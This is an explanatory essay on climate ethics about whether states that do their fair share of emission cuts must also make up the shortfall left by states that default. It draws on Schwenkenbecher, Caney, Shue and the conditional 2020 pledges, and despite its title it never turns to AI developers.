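# Must willing states make the emission cuts that other states fail to make? The arguments in climate ethics, the Paris pledge system, and the case of AI developers

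## The question and the ideas it needs

Climate ethics is the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with what people and states owe one another because of climate change. Greenhouse gas emissions have to fall, but cutting them takes money and effort, and states disagree about how much each should contribute. Much of climate ethics concerns how to divide this burden. Even if the division is fair, some states may not do their share. The others then have to decide whether to do less themselves, do only their own share, or do extra to make up the shortfall.

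Suppose ten states have to cut their emissions by 100 units between them. They are equal in every relevant respect (population, wealth, past emissions), so each has a *fair share* of 10 units. A fair share is the part of a common burden that a state would have to bear if every state did its part. Seven states cut their 10 units, and the other three cut nothing. The three states' failure is *noncompliance*, and the 30 units they leave uncut are the *slack*. The seven are *willing states*, which are states that do, or are ready to do, at least their fair share. To make up all 30 units in equal parts, each of the seven would have to cut about 4.3 more units (30 divided by 7), for a total of 14.3. A state *takes up the slack* when it does more than its fair share to make up for other states' noncompliance.

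The philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, listed three options for a willing state in such a position: to contribute less than its fair share, exactly its fair share, or more. If all seven willing states in the example choose the same option, the results are as follows.

| Each willing state cuts | Total cut | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units (less than its share) | 35 | 65 |
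| 10 units (exactly its share) | 70 | 30 |
| 12 units (more, taking up part of the slack) | 84 | 16 |
| 14.3 units (more, taking up all of it) | 100 | 0 |

The disagreement is over whether a state that stops at 10 units has done everything morality requires of it, and whether a state that stops at 5, pointing to the three that did nothing, has a good excuse. Hardly anyone would say that a state does wrong by cutting 14 out of generosity. If a willing state may do less when others fall short, its duty depends on what they do, whereas a duty to do exactly its share stays fixed at 10 and leaves any further cuts optional. Schwenkenbecher thinks that capable states must do more, but that they need take up only some of the slack, within the limits of their capacity. Other reactions are conceivable (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Climate Justice* gives a longer list by the political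 theorist Simon Caney, which includes lowering the target), but these three are the ones that concern how much a willing state itself should cut.

The figure of 4.3 holds only if all seven join in. If one of them stays at 10, the other six must each cut 5 extra units. If that one makes no cuts at all, 40 units are missing and the six must each cut about 6.7 extra.

### Mitigation, the carbon budget and the emissions gap

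Each unit in the example is a unit of *mitigation*, which means reducing greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. Replacing a coal plant with a wind farm and planting a forest are both mitigation. Building a sea wall is adaptation, because it helps people live with a changed climate but does not reduce emissions or remove gases from the air.

States have to share out the task of cutting emissions because any temperature limit also limits the total carbon dioxide that humanity can ever emit. Warming rises almost in proportion to that total, and the part still unused is called the remaining carbon budget. Forster, Walsh and colleagues estimate it every year. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) gives the figures for a limit of 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 level, and the calculation is roughly as follows. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.24°C on average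 over the decade 2016–2025. Other gases and particles will probably add 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide. At 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, that corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. Humanity had emitted 213 billion of those by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost take up about 7 billion more. These inputs are rounded, and the published result is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026.

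That budget gives only a 50% chance of staying under 1.5°C. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), a data page for the same study, puts the budget for an 83% chance at 30 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives a newer estimate of 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of emissions at the current rate. The difference between 130 and 150 billion tonnes does not mean much, because Forster and colleagues estimate that success or failure in cutting other pollutants could move the figure by around 200 billion tonnes in either direction.

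For the climate it makes no difference where a tonne of carbon dioxide comes from. The gas stays in the air long enough for winds to mix it through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a Polish power station and a tonne from an Indonesian one warm the planet equally. This is what makes taking up the slack physically possible. Smog is different: no amount of restraint in Oslo will clean the air in Delhi. A willing state does not even have to make its extra cuts at home, since it can pay for cuts in a poorer country, and Schwenkenbecher counts such help as taking up the slack. She also stresses that there is no threshold which the total must reach before any single cut does good. In the example 84 units are better than 70, even though 16 are still missing. (All this concerns the physics. Through trade and fuel prices, cuts in one place can cause emissions to rise elsewhere, an effect known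 as carbon leakage.)

The real-world counterpart of the missing 30 units is the *emissions gap*, the difference between the emissions that states' pledges would produce and those compatible with a temperature goal. Schwenkenbecher wrote about a gap of 8 to 13 billion tonnes a year in 2020, measured against a limit of 2°C. The UN Environment Programme's latest figures for 2035 are 6 billion tonnes for staying below 2°C and 16 billion for the lowest path that still returns to 1.5°C, according to a summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

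She treats the gap as a result of noncompliance, which seems mostly right, but the gap is calculated from pledges and the slack from fair shares. If all ten states in the example had pledged 7 units each and delivered them, every state would have kept its pledge, but 30 units would still be missing.

### Three principles for setting fair shares

Unlike the ten equal states in the example, real states differ in wealth, size and history. Philosophers have mostly relied on three principles to say how much of the burden each state should bear.

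The contributor pays principle, better known as "polluter pays", ties a state's share of the burden to its past and present emissions. It fits the common idea that people should clean up their own mess. But many of the people who caused early emissions could not have known about the harm, and most of them are dead. Defenders reply that ignorance has been no excuse for some decades, and that a state outlives its citizens, so the country that emitted can still bear its share. Another objection is that the principle would burden very poor people who cannot reach a decent standard of living without emitting. Caney (2009) gives the principle an important role but thinks it needs revision.

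Under the beneficiary pays principle, a state's share depends on how much it has gained from activities that caused emissions, no matter who carried them out. People in Britain today benefit from wealth that Victorian coal mining helped to create, though they did not mine the coal themselves. Some philosophers use the principle mainly to cover the emissions of people now dead, which contributor pays has difficulty handling, while others apply it more widely. The principle is weakest when an agent has benefited but is still very poor, because assigning that agent a share seems as harsh as it does under contributor pays.

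Ability to pay is the simplest principle to state. Richer states take a larger share, regardless of who caused the warming. A rich country that had run on hydropower for a century would owe as much as an equally rich one that had burned coal, which critics find hard to accept. They also point out that the principle presupposes a duty of the wealthy to help others, which not everyone grants.

The three broadly agree. Michel Bourban, in *Mitigation Duties* (2023), follows Henry Shue, one of the first philosophers to write about climate change, in concluding that under any of them the wealthy industrialised countries should carry most of the cost. They agree less about particular states. Bourban reports the results of the Greenhouse Development Rights Framework, an index that divides the worldwide effort between countries. It gives equal weight to a country's responsibility, based on its emissions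 since 1990, and its capacity, based on income per person above $8,500 a year.

| | Responsibility, 2010 | Capacity, 2010 | Combined share, 2010 | Combined share, projected for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29.2% | 29.7% | 29.4% | 21.6% |
| European Union (27 states) | 21.2% | 30.9% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Japan | 5.0% | 10.2% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 9.4% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| China | 5.4% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 21.8% |
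| India | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

The choice of indicator hardly changes the United States' share. Russia would owe four times as much if shares were based on responsibility rather than capacity, and Japan about half as much. China's combined share more than quadruples in twenty years. The results also depend on the settings. Users of a successor to this index can start counting emissions anywhere between 1850 and 2010 and set the income threshold anywhere between zero and $20,000, and no calculation can determine which year or threshold is fair.

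So states can disagree in good faith, and they also have a large financial incentive to disagree. Schwenkenbecher attributes the long failure to reach a binding treaty to tactics, real disagreement about justice, and the fear of falling behind competitors that keep polluting. Governments at opposite ends of the dispute appeal to fairness. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* gives the examples of India, which invoked a "right to grow" in its climate pledge to defend its development plans, and Donald Trump, who appealed to fairness in 2017 to justify leaving the Paris Agreement.

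### Partial compliance and nonideal theory

If states settled this argument in favour of any of the three principles, they would have a list of shares that add up to the whole task. But if some states then failed to deliver their shares, the list would not determine what should happen to the remainder. Choosing a different principle would change the shares but leave the same problem. It could also change which states fall short, though in practice it may not. Eric Brandstedt, a philosopher who reviewed this literature in *Non-Ideal Climate Justice* (2017), doubts that today's agents can plausibly claim to comply with any requirements of justice, however modest.

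*Partial compliance* is a situation in which some agents do their fair share and others do not. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls assigned such situations to nonideal theory. Ideal theory works out what justice requires on the assumption that everyone will comply, and nonideal theory deals with what to do when that assumption is false. Rawls thought that ideal theory has to come first, because without it nobody would know what nonideal theory should aim at. Brandstedt explains that other writers use "nonideal" for theories that start from political realities, or for theories about the transition to a just society, but the relevant sense for the ten states is the one about compliance.

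The share of 10 units per state comes from ideal theory. It was right on the assumption that all ten states would act, but three did not. Whether it is still right for the other seven is a separate moral question. They cannot avoid that question by stopping at 10, because the remaining 30 units would then enter the atmosphere and the burden would fall on the people harmed by the additional warming.

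The slack also has to be divided, so the principles for fair shares apply again. An equal split of 4.3 units each makes sense only among equals. If one of the seven were twice as rich as each of the others, ability to pay would assign it 7.5 of the 30 missing units and the other six 3.75 each. Brandstedt finds that climate ethicists generally favour some division by ability, whatever else they disagree about.

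He also objects to how the problem is framed, and his objection applies to the ten-state example. Talk of taking up the slack suggests that most states comply and a few do not, whereas in climate politics almost no one complies. Each willing state's burden is then much larger. With seven willing states, full replacement raises each one's effort by 43%. With two, each would have to cut 40 extra units, bringing its total to five times its fair share, and a single willing state would have to cut all 100 units.

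## Caney's six ways of responding when others do not comply

A state that would have to cut five or ten times its fair share has good reason to ask what else it could do about the cuts that others fail to make. Caney (2016) gives six possible answers in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*. He starts from the claim that noncompliance always leaves a shortfall that someone has to bear.

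Caney argues that under a theory of justice that assumes full compliance, people get the protection from climate change that they are entitled to, the duty-bearers do no more work in total than that protection requires, and the work is divided fairly among them. In the ten-state example, the 100 units set the level of protection and the total work, and the 10 units per state set the division. Once three states default, either people get less protection than they are entitled to, or the other seven states do more than their fair share.

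Caney thinks this follows by logic alone, and it does, but only because the plan contains no spare units. Suppose the ten states had agreed on 12 units each. If one defaulted, the other nine would still deliver 108. But under a plan of 120 units, every state would have to do more than protection requires, so the states would be making up for the expected noncompliance in advance.

To decide where the shortfall should lie, an agent needs to know the options. Caney first worked them out in a book chapter, *Climate Change and Non-Ideal Theory* (2016).

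### The six responses

**Lowering the target.** The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. A government that gives up on 1.5°C because too few others are cutting emissions is lowering the target. In the example, the seven would declare 70 units to be enough. The extra warming harms the people exposed to it through crop failure, disease, flooding and the loss of land to the sea.

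**Reallocating responsibility** is Caney's name for taking up the slack, which the seven states would do by cutting more than 10 units each. He compares it to an examiner marking a colleague's unmarked scripts as well as her own.

**Shifting burdens to third parties.** Some ways of cutting emissions hurt bystanders. A hydroelectric dam may drive indigenous people off their land, and an energy tax may leave poor households unable to heat their homes. Caney's examples include concerns that American corn ethanol pushed up food prices and that palm oil production for biodiesel led to land grabs in Malaysia. Governments should normally avoid such policies, but when others default, someone might argue that mitigation with harmful side effects is better than none.

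**Letting victims impose burdens on noncompliers.** Under this response, victims of climate change may treat those who caused the shortfall in ways that would be wrong if the noncompliers had done their duty. Brandstedt gives the example of a farmer in a developing country who takes low-carbon technology without permission. The idea is close to the right of resistance that Caney discusses in *Responding to Global Injustice* (2015), which starts from the case of a Kenyan farmer who stays poor because rich countries subsidise their own farmers and put tariffs on imports.

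**Compromising other moral ideals.** Many people think climate policy should respect more than justice between humans, for instance the value of wild nature. When other states do not comply, a state might flood an uninhabited valley of great natural value to generate hydroelectric power. Unlike the dam that displaces people, this one deprives nobody of anything they had a right to.

**Changing the incentives.** Agents can also try to make future noncompliance less likely by building institutions, subsidising clean technology or campaigning against support for fossil fuels. Caney cites International Energy Agency figures showing that governments spent $548 billion on fossil fuel subsidies in 2013, four times what they spent on renewables. Only 8% of the money reached the poorest fifth of the population, so the usual defence that these subsidies help the poor looks weak. He also likes the philosopher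 Thomas Pogge's proposal for an Ecological Impact Fund, which would not depend on anyone becoming more virtuous. Governments would pay into the fund, and it would reward companies for developing clean technologies and passing them on.

A state can combine these responses, but they address different problems. Changing the incentives may reduce later shortfalls, but it does not make up the 30 units already missing this year. Until it works, someone still has to bear the present shortfall.

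### How to choose

Caney proposes two principles for choosing a response. The first is that the agent should use an *integrationist* theory of justice, which treats climate change together with poverty, health, trade and migration, rather than an *isolationist* one, which has separate principles for climate change. His reason is that warming and the policies against it affect the same interests. For example, feed-in tariffs pay households for solar power they sell to the grid. They reduce emissions, but mostly better-off households can afford the panels, while all consumers fund the payments through their bills. Someone who looks only at emissions would miss that poorer households are subsidising richer ones.

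Caney's own general theory is egalitarian and global. It measures how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy or having some control over their surroundings. He does not defend the theory in this paper and invites readers who hold a different one to substitute their own.

Isolationists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people disagree deeply about justice in general, so negotiators who insist on settling it first may never reach a climate agreement. That seems a fair point about negotiations, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to tax heating fuel, because it must weigh climate against poverty anyway and needs some basis for doing so.

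A different objection concerns the idea of a fair share itself. McLaughlin (2024), in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, describes a common way of holding states responsible for their past emissions. The atmosphere, oceans and forests can safely absorb a limited amount of greenhouse gas, each agent has a fair share of that capacity, and an agent that exceeds its share is liable for some of the resulting costs. Integrationists have trouble with the idea of a fair share of this capacity, because they think people have claims to a fair total package of goods, and many different amounts of emissions are compatible with the same total. If no particular amount is a state's fair share, it is hard to say that the early industrialisers used too much.

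Caney can still call the three defaulters noncompliers, provided his general theory determines how much work each of them owed, because the 10 units in the example are a share of the work of cutting emissions, not a share of the atmosphere. But the amount owed would then change with everything else that affects people's lives. A state in a deep recession could argue, perhaps correctly, that its share had fallen from 10 units to 8. That excuse would be much harder to make under a fixed rule for emissions.

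The second principle is that agents should consider what they are in a position to do, including how they could get others to act. This depends partly on political support and partly on timing. When a coal plant nears the end of its life, the government has an opportunity that it will not have again for decades if a new coal plant replaces it. A treaty that is about to expire offers a similar opportunity.

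People disagree about how narrow the limits are. In *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, the law professor Eric Posner repeats a claim he made with David Weisbach, that the only feasible climate treaty is one that makes every state better off, by its own judgment, than it would be with no treaty. Caney rejects this claim. If Posner is right, a treaty could have willing states take up some of the slack, but only as long as each of them still expected to be better off than with no treaty. Anything beyond that would have to happen outside the treaty.

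### Bangladesh and Germany

Under both principles, the right response depends on who is responding. Caney compares three agents: one has more than it is entitled to, one has slightly less, and one has far less. Other things being equal, the first should take the lead and the second should follow, but it might be unfair to ask anything of the third. Putting it crudely in terms of countries, he says one cannot reasonably expect the same of Bangladesh as of Germany.

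Germany can pay for additional cuts without pushing its people below a decent standard of living. In Bangladesh, where many people are poor and much of the land lies close to sea level, the same demand would take resources from some of the people the cuts are supposed to protect. A Bangladeshi villager also has few emissions to cut compared with a wealthy American.

Power also matters, apart from wealth. If two people could influence whether a university sells its fossil fuel shares, the one with more influence has the greater responsibility to try. Caney therefore concludes that no single response is right for every agent. Following the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, he does accept one general duty, which is to signal that one is willing to cooperate.

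He then starts with the tasks and asks who could do each one, because he thinks this is more likely to produce results than going through every agent in turn. Developing clean energy is perhaps the most pressing task. Scientists can do the research, governments can fund it, and lawyers can draft patent rules that reward invention while still giving poor countries access to the results. Journalists and teachers can explain climate change in terms that people of different political views find convincing. Many of these jobs fall to individuals and organisations, so a government's decision about its own 10 units is only a small part of the response he describes.

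### The duties of the advantaged

The idea that better-off agents should do what others leave undone predates Caney's six responses. Brandstedt cites Caney's 2005 work as an example of the view that noncompliance can increase what compliers owe. The "polluter pays" principle has familiar gaps where emitters are dead or did not know their emissions were harmful, and Caney added the case of polluters who will not pay and whom nobody can force to pay. He argued that in all three cases the most advantaged should deal with the harm, either by cutting more or by helping people adapt. He also gave them a duty to build institutions that discourage noncompliance, an early version of changing the incentives.

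Caney admitted that this treats those who comply badly. He replied that they have a complaint against the noncompliers, but this does not entitle them to disregard the people who would suffer from the warming. If some of the advantaged refuse the extra work, he thought the others should take on at least part of it, up to a limit that he left to judgement.

In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (2010), Caney again assigns the wealthy what "polluter pays" cannot cover, which he calls the Remainder. The Remainder no longer includes noncompliance. It consists of past generations' emissions, any climate change without a human cause, and the emissions that poor people need for a decent life.

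Caney's main argument for making the wealthy pay can nevertheless be applied to noncompliance. Either the poor pay, or the wealthy pay, or nobody acts and the victims of climate change pay. Each option burdens people who are not at fault, so the wealthy cannot get out of paying by saying they didn't cause the problem. Of the three groups, they have the least to complain about. These are the only options when the emitters are dead, but noncompliance adds a fourth, making the defaulters pay, which is plainly the fairest. The argument therefore applies to noncompliance only as long as nobody can make the defaulters pay.

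In the 2010 paper, Caney also divides the burden among the wealthy. Two equally rich people can both object that a levy harms economic growth or restricts their liberty. If only one of them came by her wealth justly, she has one more good objection, so Caney would ask less of her. Applied to states, this suggests that of two equally rich compliers, the one with the cleaner history should take up less of the slack. He gives no formula for how much less.

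On this view, poor people still have some duties. They should develop without burning much fossil fuel if they can do so without great sacrifice. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that these duties are very limited.

### Whether the list is complete

Caney believes his six responses cover every option. One way to check is to see where Schwenkenbecher's three options fit among them. Doing more than a fair share is reallocation. Doing only a fair share amounts to lowering the target, even if no one announces it, because the 30 units stay in the air.

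Doing less is harder to classify among the six responses. If a willing state cuts 5 units instead of 10, the shortfall rises from 30 to 35. This could also count as adopting a lower target, but that would hide the state's reason. The state may think the target is achievable and simply refuse to make its full cuts while others fail to make theirs. Caney asks at the outset whether noncompliance releases others from their duties, but he does not list release as a separate response.

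The list also barely covers collecting from defaulters, since the only burdens on noncompliers it includes are those imposed by *victims*. If the seven states cut 14.3 units each and then billed the other three, they would not be acting as victims of climate change. Recovering a past cost is also not quite the same as changing future incentives, although the prospect of a bill might do that too. McLaughlin (2019), in *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, treats the noncompliance of developed states as a further wrong that expresses disrespect, and holds them responsible for it on top of what they already owed. Adding an entry for liability after the fact would improve the list.

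Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which could protect people without any cut in emissions. Caney's categories can cover it, though it may seem to be another omission, because they mostly concern who or what bears the burden. *Who May Geoengineer* (2021) uses it as a test case for his account of resistance. If victims used it against the wishes of noncompliers, it might count as a burden that victims impose. If a rich state used it and disturbed rainfall elsewhere, it would shift burdens to third parties. A government would still need to know whether the technology worked.

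A less obvious problem with the idea of a lower target is that the lower target may itself be just. In *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, Caney treats the just target as a balance between protecting people from harm and keeping the necessary policies from becoming unduly onerous. Cutting the same 100 units is more onerous for seven states than for ten. So the just target for seven might be somewhat lower, perhaps 95 units, and stopping there would then not be a failure of protection. This conclusion depends on whether a target should take noncompliance into account. If it should, the defaulters have some power over what their victims are entitled to.

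### One rich complier and one poor one

We can test whether the account can guide a decision by changing the ten-state example slightly. The states agree on 10 units each while they are still equal, and three then default. Of the seven willing states, five stay as they were, one becomes three times as rich as each of those five, and a cyclone leaves the last so poor that most of its people fall below a decent standard of living. The table shows three ways to reach 100 units. In the last two, the extra work is proportional to wealth.

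| Total cut by | Everyone splits the slack equally | Poor state does its original share only | Poor state does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich state | 14.3 | 21.25 | 25 |
| Each of the five others | 14.3 | 13.75 | 15 |
| The poor state | 14.3 | 10 | 0 |

Caney's account clearly rules out the equal split. It probably favours letting the poor state off altogether, since its people now have far less than they are entitled to. That would excuse it from its own 10 units as well as from any of the defaulters' 30, although the question was only who should take on the 30. An integrationist will accept this, because on that view the 10 units were fair only given how well off everyone was.

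The rich state could also pay for 10 units of cuts inside the poor one, for example by replacing its diesel generators with solar panels. The poor state would then emit less without bearing the cost. *The limit of climate justice* (2020), also by McLaughlin, discusses the widely accepted principle that the very badly off should not bear the costs of mitigation. When developed states default and nobody supplies clean alternatives, sparing the poor seems to mean letting them go on emitting. That makes successful mitigation harder, and many of the people harmed by warming are also poor.

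So the account guides action to some extent, by excluding some choices and putting the agents in a rough order. It does not produce the figure of 25 units, which depends on the assumption that the extra work should rise in proportion to wealth. Caney says only that better-off agents should go first. He also allows readers to substitute a less egalitarian theory, which could change the order too.

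It helps even less with choosing between good responses. Suppose the rich state can afford either 15 extra units of cuts now or a research programme that might make clean power so cheap that the three defaulters cut their 30 units in ten years. Caney's emphasis on clean energy favours the research, but the decision depends on how likely it is to succeed and how much harm the delay would do, which no theory of justice can tell us. *Justice in a non-ideal world* (2018) makes the related point that ideal principles are poorly suited to guiding action in non-ideal circumstances, and Caney's third principle, about opportunities and constraints, only partly fixes that.

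Brandstedt also worries that compliers who have to carry the burdens of others may lose the motivation to do even their original share. For example, if one of two siblings abandons a joint chore, the other may give up too rather than do it all. Similarly, the rich state might accept 15 units but refuse 25. Whether extra effort attracts or discourages others is an empirical matter, but an agent following Caney's advice to consider obstacles would have to take the risk seriously.

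The risk grows as compliance falls. If only the rich state and the poor one were willing to act, 80 units would be missing, and the rich state would have to cut 90 or even 100. That exceeds any plausible limit on what can be asked of a state, so reallocation could cover only a small part of the shortfall, and changing the incentives would matter far more. Brandstedt reports a proposal by the political theorist Aaron Maltais that fits this case better. For Maltais, the burden states need to divide fairly is the early, expensive steps that would make an effective international response politically possible. He assigns those steps to economically powerful states, which should take them without waiting for the rest.

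## Whether others' failure lets a state do less than its share

Maltais argues that powerful states should start cutting without waiting for others. In practice, many governments wait, or do part of their share and promise the rest once others have acted. In the ten-state example, a state that does part of its share would cut 5 units, point to the three states that cut nothing, and offer to raise its cut to 10 once they make cuts too.

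Henry Shue thinks that other states' failure does not excuse a state from doing its share. The opposite view has some everyday appeal. People who share a kitchen often stop cleaning it when one housemate never does, and most of us would sympathise. Shue developed his case over several works, and some parts of it support stronger conclusions than others.

### Shue's case against waiting

In a 2011 article, *Face Reality? After You!*, which Schwenkenbecher quotes, Shue distinguished two refusals that negotiators tend to confuse. A state may refuse to do more than its fair share until others have done theirs, or it may refuse to do even its own share until then. The United States and several other parties to the climate talks presented themselves as making the first refusal, but Shue thought they were making the second. If a state's fair share is 10 units, it makes the first refusal by stopping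 at 10 and the second by stopping at 5.

This does not yet show that stopping at 5 is wrong. For that Shue relies mainly on an argument about harm, which Shue, in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, an essay written before the Paris negotiations, sets out roughly as follows:

1. A state with high emissions contributes substantially to harming people outside its borders.
2. The harm affects vital interests, such as people's physical safety, and the victims' own governments are powerless to block it.
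3. A state may not inflict harm of this kind if it could adopt another policy that harms nobody's vital interests.
4. High-emitting states that can afford to replace fossil fuels have such a policy available.
5. What a state must do to stop its own contribution does not depend on what other states do.

It follows that these states must cut their emissions whether or not the others do.

The fifth premise is the reply to a state that waits for others to act. Shue accepts that a state's *fair* part depends on everyone else's, because the parts have to add up to the whole task. But he thinks a state can often tell what it must do to avoid harm without knowing what the other parts are. Suppose two factories dump solvent into the same river and disagree about how to divide the cost of cleaning the riverbed. Each can know that it should stop dumping before they settle that dispute, and the other's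 dumping doesn't excuse its own.

Emissions are harder to deal with than solvent, because no state can stop emitting overnight. Shue therefore objects only to *excessive* emissions, meaning those beyond an unavoidable portion of what the carbon budget still permits. But working out a state's portion requires dividing up the budget, which brings back the dispute about shares. This makes no practical difference for a rich state far above any plausible portion, but the harm argument alone cannot determine how much a middle-income state close to its portion has to cut.

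A government might also protest that it cannot do its share because nobody has agreed what the share is. Shue answers that the same states should start under all three of the usual principles. A state that ranks high on all of them knows enough to begin, and states need to agree on exact shares only later, to settle when it may stop. The index figures given earlier support him for the United States, whose share in 2010 was nearly the same by either measure. Russia's two figures differed widely, but a Russian government that had done nothing could have started by working towards the lower one. India's were both close to zero, so Shue's argument gives no reason to have demanded much of India in 2010.

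Shue does not deny that the waiting state has been cheated. Shue (2015), *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, draws on the philosopher Anja Karnein to explain why this does not reduce what the state owes the victims. Suppose a woman owes a friend $10, and a stranger cheats her out of $5. She cannot justify repaying her friend only $5 by pointing to her loss, because her complaint is against the stranger. Likewise, the seven willing states have a complaint against the three defaulters, and they cannot settle it at the expense of people whose crops fail. Caney had made much the same point in 2005.

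Shue kept to this view in his book *The Pivotal Generation* (2021). In a passage quoted in a Current Affairs interview with him, *The World Needs Many New Climate Activists Right Now*, he accuses the United States of keeping the benefits of its industrialisation while spreading the damage across the world. He adds that the Chinese, Russian and Brazilian governments evade their responsibilities in similar ways, and that this excuses "no one, them or us".

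### How far the case reaches

If these arguments succeed, they show that each willing state must cut 10 units, but not that any state must cut 14.3. The factory owner who has closed his own pipe has stopped his own harm, even if his neighbour's pipe is still running. He may also have a duty to do something about the neighbour's pipe, but that would need a different argument. The principles' agreement on which states should start does not provide one, because it leaves open how far those states must go.

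The carbon budget complicates this a little. If a state's permissible emissions are a portion of the remaining budget, every tonne the defaulters emit shrinks that portion, and willing states have to cut faster just to avoid excess. The duty not to harm would then by itself require them to take up some of the slack. If each portion was fixed at the outset, the defaulters' emissions don't change it. Shue's definition of excessive emissions fits either reading, but the second seems to suit his argument better, because on the first a state could not work out what it must do without knowing what the others have done.

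Shue himself goes further in the 2015 article and plainly accepts a duty to take up the slack. If two children are drowning and two adults could each save one, but one adult walks away, he thinks the other ought to save both, provided she can do so safely. Her duty is limited by what it is reasonable for her to bear, not by her fair share.

Shue, however, applies the argument to slack between generations. The people who failed to do their share are Americans of his own age, who were in their prime when the first international climate assessment appeared in 1990 and wasted the next two decades. Today's working-age adults must do extra as a result. Nobody can now make the cuts that the older generation should have made in 1995, but a defaulting state could still start cutting. To apply the argument to states, one must therefore add that the defaulters will not act in time. Shue's example of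 the drowning children suggests that he would accept this extension, since both adults in it are alive and able to help, but he does not make it in the article.

*The Pivotal Generation* does not clearly take that position either. According to Hormio's *Who has a moral responsibility to slow climate change?*, the book places the responsibility on people now living in affluent states, who are the first to understand what fossil fuels do to the climate and perhaps the last who can prevent some of the worst effects. Hormio mostly agrees but finds the book's "we" too broad, because it groups ministers and oil executives, who have known the facts for decades, with members of the public who may never have heard of a tipping point. A similar difficulty arises between states. If the affluent states have a duty to act as a group and the United States drops out, it is still unclear whether Germany's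 own part has grown.

In the interview about the book, Shue sounds more restrained than in 2015. He denies that America should fix everything, and says that a country's contribution to the solution should be roughly proportional to its contribution to the problem. Under that rule, a state could finish its part while 30 units were still missing. The two statements are compatible if states should divide the work proportionally when all of them take part, but the willing ones should do more, up to the limit of what is reasonable, when some do not. But this is an interpretation, and Shue's firmest conclusion is still the one about a state's own share.

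### Withholding as a sanction

The best argument for cutting only 5 units is that it might get the defaulting states to make their own cuts. Schwenkenbecher, who credits many of the ideas to Lawford-Smith, takes this argument seriously. A state that withdraws its cooperation lowers the total cut for now, but may raise it later by showing the others that they gain nothing by freeloading.

Such a sanction can look attractive. Suppose the units in the example are yearly cuts, and the seven willing states announce that they will cut 5 each until the three defaulters join in, and 10 each from then on. The world gets 35 units of cuts a year instead of 70 while the sanction lasts, and 100 a year if it works. Over ten years, a sanction that succeeds after one year produces 935 units of cuts. If the seven give up after one year and go back to 10 each, the total is 665, compared with 700 if they had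 never tried. The sanction therefore needs only about a 13% chance of success to be worth trying, on average. And because warming depends on total emissions over time, cuts made in later years can largely make up for cuts missed in the first.

The cheaper, shorter sanction is also the least likely to work, because defaulters can do this arithmetic too. If they expect the seven to give up after a year, they only have to wait a year. A three-year sanction is harder to wait out, but it costs more and needs a 50% chance of success to break even over the same ten years.

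Schwenkenbecher's conditions for success are demanding as well. Other states have to recognise the withdrawal as a punishment. But a government that cuts only 5 units to punish defaulters saves as much money as one that cuts only 5 because it would rather not pay, and outsiders will suspect the second motive. The others must also believe the threat, and they must want a stable climate more than the savings from doing nothing, or the prospect of more warming will not deter them. Withholding cuts may even backfire, because states that dislike being exploited will see another competitor doing less and reduce their own efforts.

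A tariff on a defaulter's steel hurts mainly the defaulter and its customers, but extra emissions used as a sanction warm the whole planet. The people least able to protect themselves suffer most, including many who are not yet born. The seven states would be punishing three governments by harming people who had no say in what those governments did. They would be acting like the woman with the $10 debt if she hoped that her friend's loss would shame the stranger into paying.

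Later cuts also cannot make up for every loss. Shue's 2015 article discusses 2014 research which found that the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet was already irreversible, though it would probably take two or three centuries. He argues that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster and pass unnoticed. The same worry applies to a government that plans to emit more now and remove the carbon from the air later. Hormio reports Shue's reply in *The Pivotal Generation* that the climate may pass a tipping point before the removal happens, making the change permanent even if the excess carbon is not.

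Schwenkenbecher concludes that withholding cuts is wrong when the stakes are this high and the others will likely just keep failing. This seems right, but a state with leverage over a particular defaulter, and good evidence that the defaulter would respond, could in principle justify withholding its cuts for a short time. It would have to explain why it could not use that leverage another way, such as through trade, while still cutting its 10 units.

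### The conditional pledges for 2020

Governments have tried a milder version of this. Before 2020, several announced one target they would meet in any case and a higher one that depended on what others did. Australia promised to cut emissions by 5% from their 2000 level by 2020. It would cut them by 15% under a global agreement in which major developing economies substantially restrained their emissions and advanced economies made commitments comparable to its own, and by 25% if the agreement was ambitious enough to hold greenhouse gases at or below the equivalent of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The European Union promised 20%, or 30% if other countries made similar commitments in an international agreement. Japan offered to cut emissions to 25% below their 1990 level, and Norway to 40% below, if countries reached a comprehensive agreement.

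Whether such a pledge is objectionable depends on how large the state's fair share is. If the European Union's fair share was 20%, the other 10 points were an offer to do more than its share, and nobody could complain that the offer was conditional. But if its share was 30% or above, the union was holding back part of what it owed. Schwenkenbecher has no doubt that Australia's 5% was far below its fair share under full compliance. By Shue's distinction, Australia was making the worse of the two refusals.

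By 2013, when Schwenkenbecher wrote, the conditional offers had not produced the binding global agreement they were meant to encourage. In 2011 governments had agreed to negotiate one by 2015, but it was not supposed to take effect before 2020, the year for which they had set their targets. A state that waited for a treaty in force before adopting its higher target would have had no time left to meet it. The emissions gap for 2020 also remained open. This does not prove that the offers had no influence, since some governments might have pledged even less without them.

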